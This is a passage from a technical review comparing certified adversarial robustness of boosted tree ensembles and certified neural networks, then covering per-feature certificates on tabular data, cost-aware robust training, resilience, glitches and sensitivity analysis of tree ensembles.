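The trees' errors of 12.46% on MNIST and 23.17% on Fashion-MNIST are exact, although the paper lists them as upper bounds. According to its appendix, they come from a mixed-integer program that ran for 5.5 days on MNIST and 3.3 days on Fashion-MNIST. The tree-wise bound took less than five seconds per test set and gave looser upper bounds of 15.8% and 25.9%. For CIFAR-10, the upper and lower bounds are the same, so 74.69% must also be exact, though the paper gives no solver time for it.

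The models rank in the same order with the fast bound. The trees' certified error is then 15.8% on MNIST, still lower than that of two of the three networks, and 25.9% on Fashion-MNIST, still the lowest of all the models.

More importantly, the table compares exact errors for trees with upper bounds for networks. Attacks fooled Xiao's MNIST network on 7.95% of the images, and the proof did not cover 19.32%. The network's true error lies between these figures and could be lower than the trees' 12.46%. On Fashion-MNIST, the trees definitely have the lower error, because attacks fooled both networks on more images than any attacker could fool the trees on.

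The fast bound is looser here than on two-class problems. It overstates the exact error by 3.3 points on MNIST and 2.7 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with at most 0.5 for the two-class trees of depth 4. Training the classes separately may be the cause, but the trees were also much deeper, and no experiment isolates either factor.

Depth also complicates the comparison with Chen and colleagues. Their models had exact robust errors of 31.2% on ten-digit MNIST and 65.1% on Fashion-MNIST, with almost the same ordinary error as the trees trained on the bound. But their trees had a depth of 8, and Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge that deeper trees might have done better. On the two-class digit problems, where both methods used depth 4, the robust error of Chen and colleagues' four-case method was about twice that of training on the bound. With unequal depths, it was 2.5 times as high on MNIST and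 2.8 times as high on Fashion-MNIST, so depth probably explains only part of the difference.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper wrote that deep networks easily surpass its MNIST result. One of the three networks in the published comparison clearly did. The reviewer thought the real advantage of trees was that people can read them.

### Why MNIST suits pixel thresholds

An ε of 0.3 is almost a third of the range from black to white, but it removes little of the information a tree needs on MNIST. Most pixels are pure black or white, too far from the thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where robust training tends to place its splits, for an attacker to push them across. A threshold at 0.5 in effect rounds each pixel to black or white, and the attacker can change the result only for pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which are a minority in any image and presumably lie at the edges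 of the strokes.

This protection ends abruptly at ε = 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey, and no classifier can tell the digits apart.

CIFAR-10 looks easier than MNIST by one measure, the distance between images of different classes. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements showing that such images are always more than 0.73 apart in MNIST and more than 0.21 apart in CIFAR-10. The conflicts that Vos and Verwer use to limit robust accuracy occur only when these distances are at most 0.6 in MNIST and 0.063 in CIFAR-10. Neither dataset therefore contains any conflicts, and the smallest distance is more than 3 times the threshold in CIFAR-10, compared with about 1.2 times in MNIST.

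The trees nevertheless do much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, mainly because they misclassify far more images even without an attack. Their error before the attack is 58.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.7% on MNIST. The attack adds 16.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.8 points on MNIST. MNIST digits are centred, so ink at a given place is good evidence for some digits and against others. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph and vary in colour, so the brightness of one pixel is very weak evidence that the photograph shows a cat.

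### Certified networks since 2019

Gowal and colleagues' network, the best in the 2019 comparison, uses interval bound propagation. From the box of allowed inputs, this method computes a range for every unit in the first layer, then uses those ranges to compute the next layer's, and so on to the output. It resembles the tree-wise bound in that it can combine worst values that no single image produces together, such as those of two units that depend on the same pixel. Training on the interval bound pushes the network towards weights for which the bound is tight.

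Later methods combine the interval bound with attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a network on attacked images. They then train a second network to match the first one's outputs while keeping its own interval bound low. Finally, a solver proves robustness by searching through cases, much like the solvers for trees.

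The other approach builds the guarantee into the network's units. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A unit in an ℓ∞-distance network, the design that Zhang and colleagues improved, computes

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b,$$

the largest difference between the input and a stored pattern $w$, plus a constant. If no input moves by more than ε, this largest difference cannot change by more than ε either. The same holds for the next layer and for every layer after it. Each class score therefore moves by at most ε, and the lead of the winning class over any other shrinks by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a lead of more than 0.063 proves the prediction robust. Networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs are called 1-Lipschitz. The proof takes one ordinary run of the network, so cheap certificates are no longer peculiar to trees and stumps. It is not an exact check,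 though, because a prediction with a smaller lead may also be safe.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) generalises this design in a network called SortNet. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) trained SortNet on up to ten million additional generated images. The table compares these networks with the 2019 models. The retuned interval results come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), which ran the main training methods with the same code and careful tuning.

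| Dataset, ε | Model | Year | Test error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2019 | 2.68 | 12.46 |
| | Interval bounds, Gowal | 2018 | 1.66 | 8.05 |
| | ℓ∞-distance network | 2021 | 1.44 | 6.80 |
| | Interval bounds, retuned | 2024 | 1.46 | 6.20 |
| | Melis and colleagues | 2026 | 1.15 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boosted trees | 2019 | 58.46 | 74.69 |
| | Interval bounds, Gowal | 2018 | 50.51 | 67.96 |
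| | Interval bounds, retuned | 2024 | 51.49 | 64.72 |
| | Melis and colleagues | 2026 | 46.31 | 64.16 |
| | SortNet | 2022 | 45.16 | 59.61 |
| | SortNet, generated images | 2023 | 45.25 | 58.22 |

The gap in certified error between the trees and the best network has grown on both datasets, from 4.4 to 6.4 points on MNIST and from 6.7 to 16.5 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the network's certified error is now less than half the trees'. The trees' figures have not changed, partly because later work on robust trees, such as that of Guo and colleagues, concentrated on pairs of image classes instead of all ten. A new ten-class ensemble might do better.

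On CIFAR-10, the best certified network's error on unattacked images is 13.2 percentage points lower than the trees', which accounts for four-fifths of its lead in certified error. On MNIST, the difference in error on unattacked images accounts for only 1.5 points of the 6.4-point gap.

Progress on MNIST has nearly stopped. Almost all of the improvement since Gowal's network came from running the same basic method better. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks image by image and found 452 of the 10,000 test images that none could certify. If the networks had failed independently, there should have been no such images, so some digits seem to be hard for every current method.

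Certified networks have more room to improve on CIFAR-10. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255, but the best of them certifies 41.8% of the images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, gives 74% as the highest accuracy under attack for a network without a certificate. That network was trained on 300 million generated images.

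The trees are harder to compare with neural networks on Fashion-MNIST. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy on this dataset, but neither Mao and colleagues nor Melis and colleagues include it in their benchmarks.

### Were the networks over-regularised?

Andriushchenko and Hein found that trees that look at individual pixel values performed almost as well as convolutional networks. They took this as a strong sign that certified networks were over-regularised, particularly at large radii, meaning that training them to be provably robust had restricted them so heavily that they lost most of their advantage over trees.

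Mao and colleagues have since measured this restriction. For each network, they compared the widths of the interval bound and the best possible bound, using a linear approximation of the network around each input. A ratio close to 1 means the interval bound is almost exact, which requires strong constraints on the weights.

At small radii, the results fit the 2019 reading very well. The networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, mixing attacks into plain interval training raised certified accuracy from 56.0% to 64.4% and ordinary accuracy from 67.5% to 78.8%.

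But this pattern does not hold at the larger radii used in the comparison with trees. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same change of method raised certified accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.4%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.3%. On MNIST at 0.3, the best method in the benchmark was 0.15 points ahead of plain interval training, less than the sampling error on 10,000 images. So the restriction on the older networks lowered their ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six points without improving certified accuracy, but relaxing it has hardly reduced certified error.

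Some certified networks needed more regularisation. Mao and colleagues found that published training settings often led to overfitting, which they corrected with a stronger penalty on large weights. SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 39.7% to 37.4% when Altstidl and colleagues removed dropout, a standard safeguard against overfitting. The version without dropout did better only when trained with the generated images.

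The larger gains at 8/255 came from a different kind of unit, which suggests that the interval bound combined with ordinary units was the greater limitation. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, for a certain three-point dataset, interval bounds cannot certify every point with any ordinary network, even though a robust classifier exists. They also show that an ℓ∞-distance network with one hidden unit per training image can certify every training image in MNIST or CIFAR-10. This network stores the training images and finds the nearest one, so the result gives no guarantee for new images.

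Certified accuracy depends on training as well as architecture. The first ℓ∞-distance networks certified 33.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. Training replaced the maximum in each unit with a smoother function. Zhang and colleagues found that this could make the class scores change hundreds of times faster than the inputs, so the gaps between scores early in training showed little about robustness. With a loss function that accounted for this, the same architecture certified 40.1%.

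Trees and networks therefore had nearly equal certified error in 2019 for more than one reason. The networks were more restricted than necessary, at least in ordinary accuracy, and their bounds were poor. On MNIST, the black and white pixels also made the task unusually easy for the trees.

### Traffic signs recognised from a few pixels

The splits in a tree show which pixels a certified prediction depends on. Andriushchenko and Hein counted how often each model split on each feature. On the digit pairs, robust training shifted the splits towards pixels nearer the border of the image. On the breast-cancer data, the robust trees used features such as texture, area and radius much less often than ordinary trees did.

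The traffic sign results were the most troubling, because the ordinary trees and both kinds of robustly trained trees relied mainly on a few pixels to tell a speed limit of 100 from a roadworks sign and ignored almost all of the image. Yet the trees trained on the bound had an exact robust error of only 4.7%. Andriushchenko and Hein expect that shifting the images by several pixels would completely ruin these models.

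The certificate is still correct, but it covers only changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, about 3% of the range. Moving the sign by one pixel can change a point on its edge from white to red or black, a far larger change. Ignoring most of the image may even make the proof easier, since altering pixels that the trees never test cannot affect the prediction. A low certified error therefore does not show that a model has learned what a roadworks sign looks like.

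Mao and colleagues tested their certified networks on digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as stripes drawn across the image. Certified training usually worked better than ordinary training, but not when the brightness changed. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted images.

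## What an ℓ∞ certificate covers on tabular data (2021–2026)

On images, ε means the same thing for every feature because each feature is the brightness of a pixel or colour channel, whereas the columns of a table have no common unit. Experiments on tabular data usually scale each column to the range 0 to 1 and apply one ε to all of them, so the change that a certificate covers, in a column's original units, depends on that column's range.

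Suppose a bank does this with its loan applications and certifies a decision at ε = 0.05:

| Feature | Range in the data | Change covered |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $0 to $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Age | 18 to 98 | 4 years |
| Late payments in the past year | 0 to 12 | 0.6, so not even one payment |
| Owns a home | 0 or 1 | 0.05, so no real change |

For an applicant who earns $40,000, the certificate covers any income from $15,000 to $65,000, but it does not cover an additional late payment or a false claim to own a home. The income range it covers also depends on the other applicants' incomes. If one of them earned $5 million, the same ε would cover an income change of up to $250,000.

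Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that robustness on tabular data should be judged by how much a change costs the attacker and how much the attack brings in, not by how close the changed input is to the original. Their example is a fraud detector that sees the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or how far an Android phone is from an iPhone, and the fraudster doesn't need the change to look small.

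### Separate limits for each feature

A verifier can give each feature its own limits without losing the geometry that makes the exact methods work. If the attacker can lower feature $k$ by at most $l_k$ and raise it by at most $h_k$, the reachable inputs form the set

$$[x_1 - l_1,\, x_1 + h_1] \times \cdots \times [x_d - l_d,\, x_d + h_d],$$

which is still a box. For the loan, the bank could allow income to rise by $10,000 but not fall, and hold age fixed. The check of a single tree, the sorting method for stumps and the tree-wise bound all work as before, since they only need the ends of each interval. In a large-spread ensemble, thresholds on feature $k$ in different trees would have to be more than $l_k + h_k$ apart instead of 2ε.

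If each feature's limit is the same in both directions, existing software works unchanged. Dividing each feature and its thresholds by that limit turns the box into an ordinary ℓ∞ box with ε = 1. Other rescalings work too, because a tree only checks which side of a threshold a value is on. On a logarithmic scale, for example, a fixed radius covers the same percentage change in a low income as in a high one.

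The stump method can also handle categorical features, because the verifier can use the most harmful replacement category, as Horváth and colleagues do in their joint certificates. If the dataset stores a category as several yes-or-no columns, the verifier has to treat them as one feature so that the attacker cannot choose two categories at once.

### Links between features

The stump method stops being exact when the allowed values of one feature depend on another. For example, suppose a malware detector uses a file's code size, data size and total size, and classifies the file as malware if its score is positive. The file has 60 KB of code and 40 KB of data. The attacker can change each part by up to 10 KB, so the total can change by up to 20 KB.

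| Stump | Threshold | Output below | Output from the threshold upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55 KB | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Data | 35 KB | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | 105 KB | +1.2 | −0.5 |

Treating the features separately gives a worst-case score of −1.5, but this requires both parts to shrink while the total grows, which is impossible in a real file. The worst real file has less code and less data, and it scores 0.2, so the detector is safe. The separate calculation still gives a valid lower bound, because its box contains every real file, but the bound is not exact. A mixed-integer program can include the link between the parts and the total as an extra constraint, although it may take much longer.

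A shared budget also links the features. Kireev and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker pays more to change more features, which separate limits on each feature cannot express. Treant's attacker rules include such a budget. For stumps, finding the worst attack within a shared budget is again a knapsack problem, and the table that Wang and colleagues used for ℓ1 attacks should also work for costs in dollars. It requires only the lowest contribution of each feature for each amount spent, so the cost need not be a distance and could be, for example, the price of changing devices.

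The budget can also vary between inputs. A fraudster who gains $g$ from a successful fraud and wants a profit of at least $\tau$ can spend at most $g - \tau$. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, defences that treated all examples as equally important could reduce robustness against attackers who valued some examples more than others.

### Training with unequal costs

In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) train with different limits on how far an attacker can change each feature. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and lower-cost changes get wider limits. The expert considers what the attacker would have to buy, whether the attack would still work, and whether the change would look suspicious. The limits can also depend on the example, for instance by letting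 only malicious examples change.

Like the four-case score, the algorithm judges each split by its worst case. But it goes one at a time through the training points that could cross the threshold within these limits, placing each on whichever side makes the split worse. It finds the worst attack in the eight-point example where the four-case score misses it. It does not always find the worst attack, but across four benchmark datasets it found a more harmful arrangement than the four-case score for 88% to 99.7% of the splits and a less harmful one for at most 8.6%.

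Yizheng Chen and colleagues tested the method on spam links posted on Twitter, using 25 features and about 127,000 test examples. Some features describe the servers behind a link. Spammers can easily reuse a server more often, but to reuse it less they must rent more servers. The most expensive changes involve the servers that host the harmful pages, because those servers must be run by operators willing to ignore complaints.

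The table compares some of the boosted models. The last column gives the average minimum cost of a successful attack, found with a mixed-integer program. Moving a low-cost feature costs twice as much as moving a negligible-cost feature by the same amount, and moving a medium-cost feature costs four times as much. The attack cannot change high-cost features.

| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Cost to evade |
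|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Four-case score, ε = 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Four-case score, ε = 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| Four-case score, ε = 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, limits 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, limits 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

The first cost-aware model has an evasion cost 10.6 times that of the ordinary model. The second beats the four-case model with ε = 0.03 on accuracy, false positives and all four cost measures in the paper. The two four-case models with larger ε have even higher evasion costs, but they flag 7% to 12% of harmless links. Unequal limits therefore give a better trade-off between evasion cost and false positives, though part of this advantage may come from the better search for harmful arrangements, which also differs between the two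 methods.

Wider limits did not always help. With limits of 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 and 0, accuracy fell to 93.85% and the cost to evade fell to 0.034.

These costs are averages and don't provide certificates for particular inputs. A certificate for limits chosen this way would also depend on the expert's ratings. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

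### Resilience to a different test set

Certified error also depends on which points are in the test set. In *Beyond Robustness* (2022), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues illustrate this with one small tree and two test sets of ten points each. The points in the second set lie close to those in the first. The tree's accuracy is 90% on both sets, but its robust accuracy is 70% on the first and 40% on the second, where more points lie near a threshold.

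They propose a stricter measure, resilience. A classifier is resilient at a test point $x$ if it is robust at $x$ and stable at every input within a distance ρ of $x$. It doesn't have to be correct at these neighbours, because their true labels are unknown. In the example, resilience is 40% on both test sets.

Against an ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε, resilience over an ℓ∞ neighbourhood of radius ρ is the same as robustness at radius ε + ρ. The attacks on all the neighbours together fill the box of that radius around $x$. Neighbours less than ε apart must get the same prediction, so the prediction must be constant throughout the box. Calzavara and colleagues write that ordinary robustness verifiers cannot readily prove resilience, but in this case running one at radius ε + ρ is enough. If the attacker can change only one feature, as in their experiments, the attacks fill $d$ boxes, each longer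 along a different feature. A verifier that accepts a different limit for each feature can check these boxes one by one.

Their own method looks for stable regions without using test data. For each tree, it records which inputs can reach each leaf with and without an attack. Suppose the root tests whether $x_1 \le 10$ and the attacker can change one feature by up to 1. Inputs with $x_1$ up to 10 reach the left branch without an attack, and inputs with $x_1$ between 10 and 11 can reach it under attack, which uses up the attacker's budget. A region may be unstable if its inputs can reach one label without an attack and the other label with one.

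For a forest, the method starts with the regions that may be unstable in at least one tree. It removes those where the forest's vote provably stays the same and splits the undecided ones into smaller boxes. The process can stop at any time, and everything outside the remaining regions is proved stable. The result applies to any test set. A classifier can also decline to answer outside the proved regions, so that every input it answers has a guarantee.

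Calzavara and colleagues tested single trees and forests of up to nine trees on four datasets, with an attacker who could change one feature. They also replaced every test point with a random neighbour, repeated this 100 times, and counted the points for which the model was not robust on at least one of these neighbours. This gives an upper limit on resilience, while the stability analysis gives a lower limit.

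| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, depth 5 | sensorless | 100% | 93.3% | 39.9–40.1% |
| Ordinary forest, 9 trees | sensorless | 100% | 99.2% | 90.5–94.2% |
| Ordinary forest, 9 trees | breast-cancer | 96.3% | 94.1% | 88.9–93.3% |
| Treant forest, 9 trees | breast-cancer | 97.0% | 95.6% | 86.7–88.9% |

The first tree looks nearly safe on the original test points, but more than half of those points have a vulnerable neighbour within 0.03 on each feature. On breast-cancer, the Treant forest has higher robust accuracy than the ordinary forest but is no more resilient, and probably less.

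The stability analysis took seconds for a nine-tree forest on the diabetes data and about 16 minutes for a 17-tree forest. Calzavara and colleagues report signs of scaling problems in early experiments on MNIST. The analysis takes much longer than repeated box checks, which is justified only if one needs results that hold without a test set.

### Glitches anywhere in the input space

No useful classifier can be stable everywhere, because inputs just on either side of its decision boundary get different answers. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues therefore look for a more specific fault in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025). For example, if a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7, it should not accept an otherwise identical applicant with 8.65.

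A glitch consists of three inputs, $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$, that differ only in feature $i$, with $x$ in the middle. The output falls and then rises again, or rises and then falls. The magnitude of the glitch is at least α if

$$\frac{\min\{\,|F(x) - F(x^-)|,\; |F(x^+) - F(x)|\,\}}{x_i^+ - x_i^-} \ge \alpha.$$

The three-stump example from the section on exact training contains one. As $x_1$ increases, stumps A and B together return 0.1, then 1.0, then 0.4. The smaller jump is 0.6 and the thresholds are 0.2 apart, so the magnitude can come arbitrarily close to $0.6/0.2 = 3$. These opposing steps also made the stump-wise bound too low.

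In a sum of stumps, such glitches are visible in each feature's graph. In deeper trees, a feature's effect depends on other features, and Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether a glitch above a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. They search for glitches that flip the predicted class and then flip it back, using a mixed-integer program with three copies of the ensemble's variables, one for each input.

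They found glitches in all 15 models in their main comparison, which had 4 to 1,000 trees. In an ordinary webspam model, 98 of the 99 features had one. Models trained with the four-case score also had glitches, though on the diabetes data the number of affected features fell from eight to six. The search for the largest glitch reached its 5,000-second limit on five models.

Glitches were much rarer than robustness failures close to test points. Near the sampled points, a robustly trained ijcnn1 model had 258 robustness failures and 34 glitches, while an ordinary model with 1,000 trees had 2,352 failures and no glitches. Glitches might therefore help an auditor pick out the more suspicious failures, but not every glitch is a mistake. For instance, a medical risk can be high at both very low and very high values of a measurement, although a sudden reversal over a tiny range is harder to justify.

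The paper's main example comes from a model that predicts whether a breast mass is malignant. As a measure of dents in the cell boundaries rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the predicted likelihood falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rises to 0.71. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. The model does have this glitch, but no patient could have the listed measurements, because they include a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius and a standard error cannot be negative.

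### Counting sensitive regions

The same problem arises in work on sensitivity, which tests whether changing only certain features can alter a decision. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (2025), Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues look for two inputs that differ only in those features but get different decisions. Their slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, give the example of two loan applicants who get opposite, confident decisions when their only difference is that one spends $55,000 and the other $50,000.

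Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, require the pair to lie close to the dataset, because earlier methods often returned examples far from the training data. They also prove that the search over the whole input space is NP-hard even for trees of depth 1. A stump ensemble is easy to check around a given input, but this search must also find values for the other features that bring the score close enough to zero for a change in the sensitive feature to change the prediction. That can be as hard as finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

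One pair doesn't show how common the problem is, so *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the affected regions. The ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the output is constant within each box. A box counts as sensitive if crossing at most a given number of thresholds on the sensitive features leads to another box whose output differs by more than a chosen gap. In the paper's two-tree example, two features with two thresholds each give nine boxes. With a gap of 80 and one crossing allowed, two neighboring boxes are sensitive, because their outputs, −15 and 70, differ by 85.

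The tool XCount fixes the sensitive features at two settings at a time, which removes many branches from the trees. It then counts the values of the other features for which the two outputs differ enough. The same box can turn up in several of these comparisons, so XCount estimates the number of distinct boxes from a random sample. In the experiments, each estimate was guaranteed to be within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were that close.

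Naik and colleagues ran XCount on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, allowing 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. XCount solved 1,552 problems, and the next best tool solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

They suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But XCount counts boxes regardless of their size or how many people they contain. A box between incomes of $40,000 and $40,100 counts as much as one that covers every income above $200,000, so 1% of the boxes could contain most applicants or none. Similarly, crossing one threshold can mean a change of a few dollars or many thousands.

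The count of sensitive boxes is easier to interpret when models are compared on the same boxes. Naik and colleagues compared census models trained with different penalties on large leaf values, using boxes drawn from the thresholds of all the models. Stronger penalties led to fewer sensitive boxes and hardly changed accuracy, which they read as evidence that the penalty reduces overfitting. But the penalty also shrinks the outputs, and the required gap stayed at 0.5, so the count could fall even if the models' decisions were just as easy to change.
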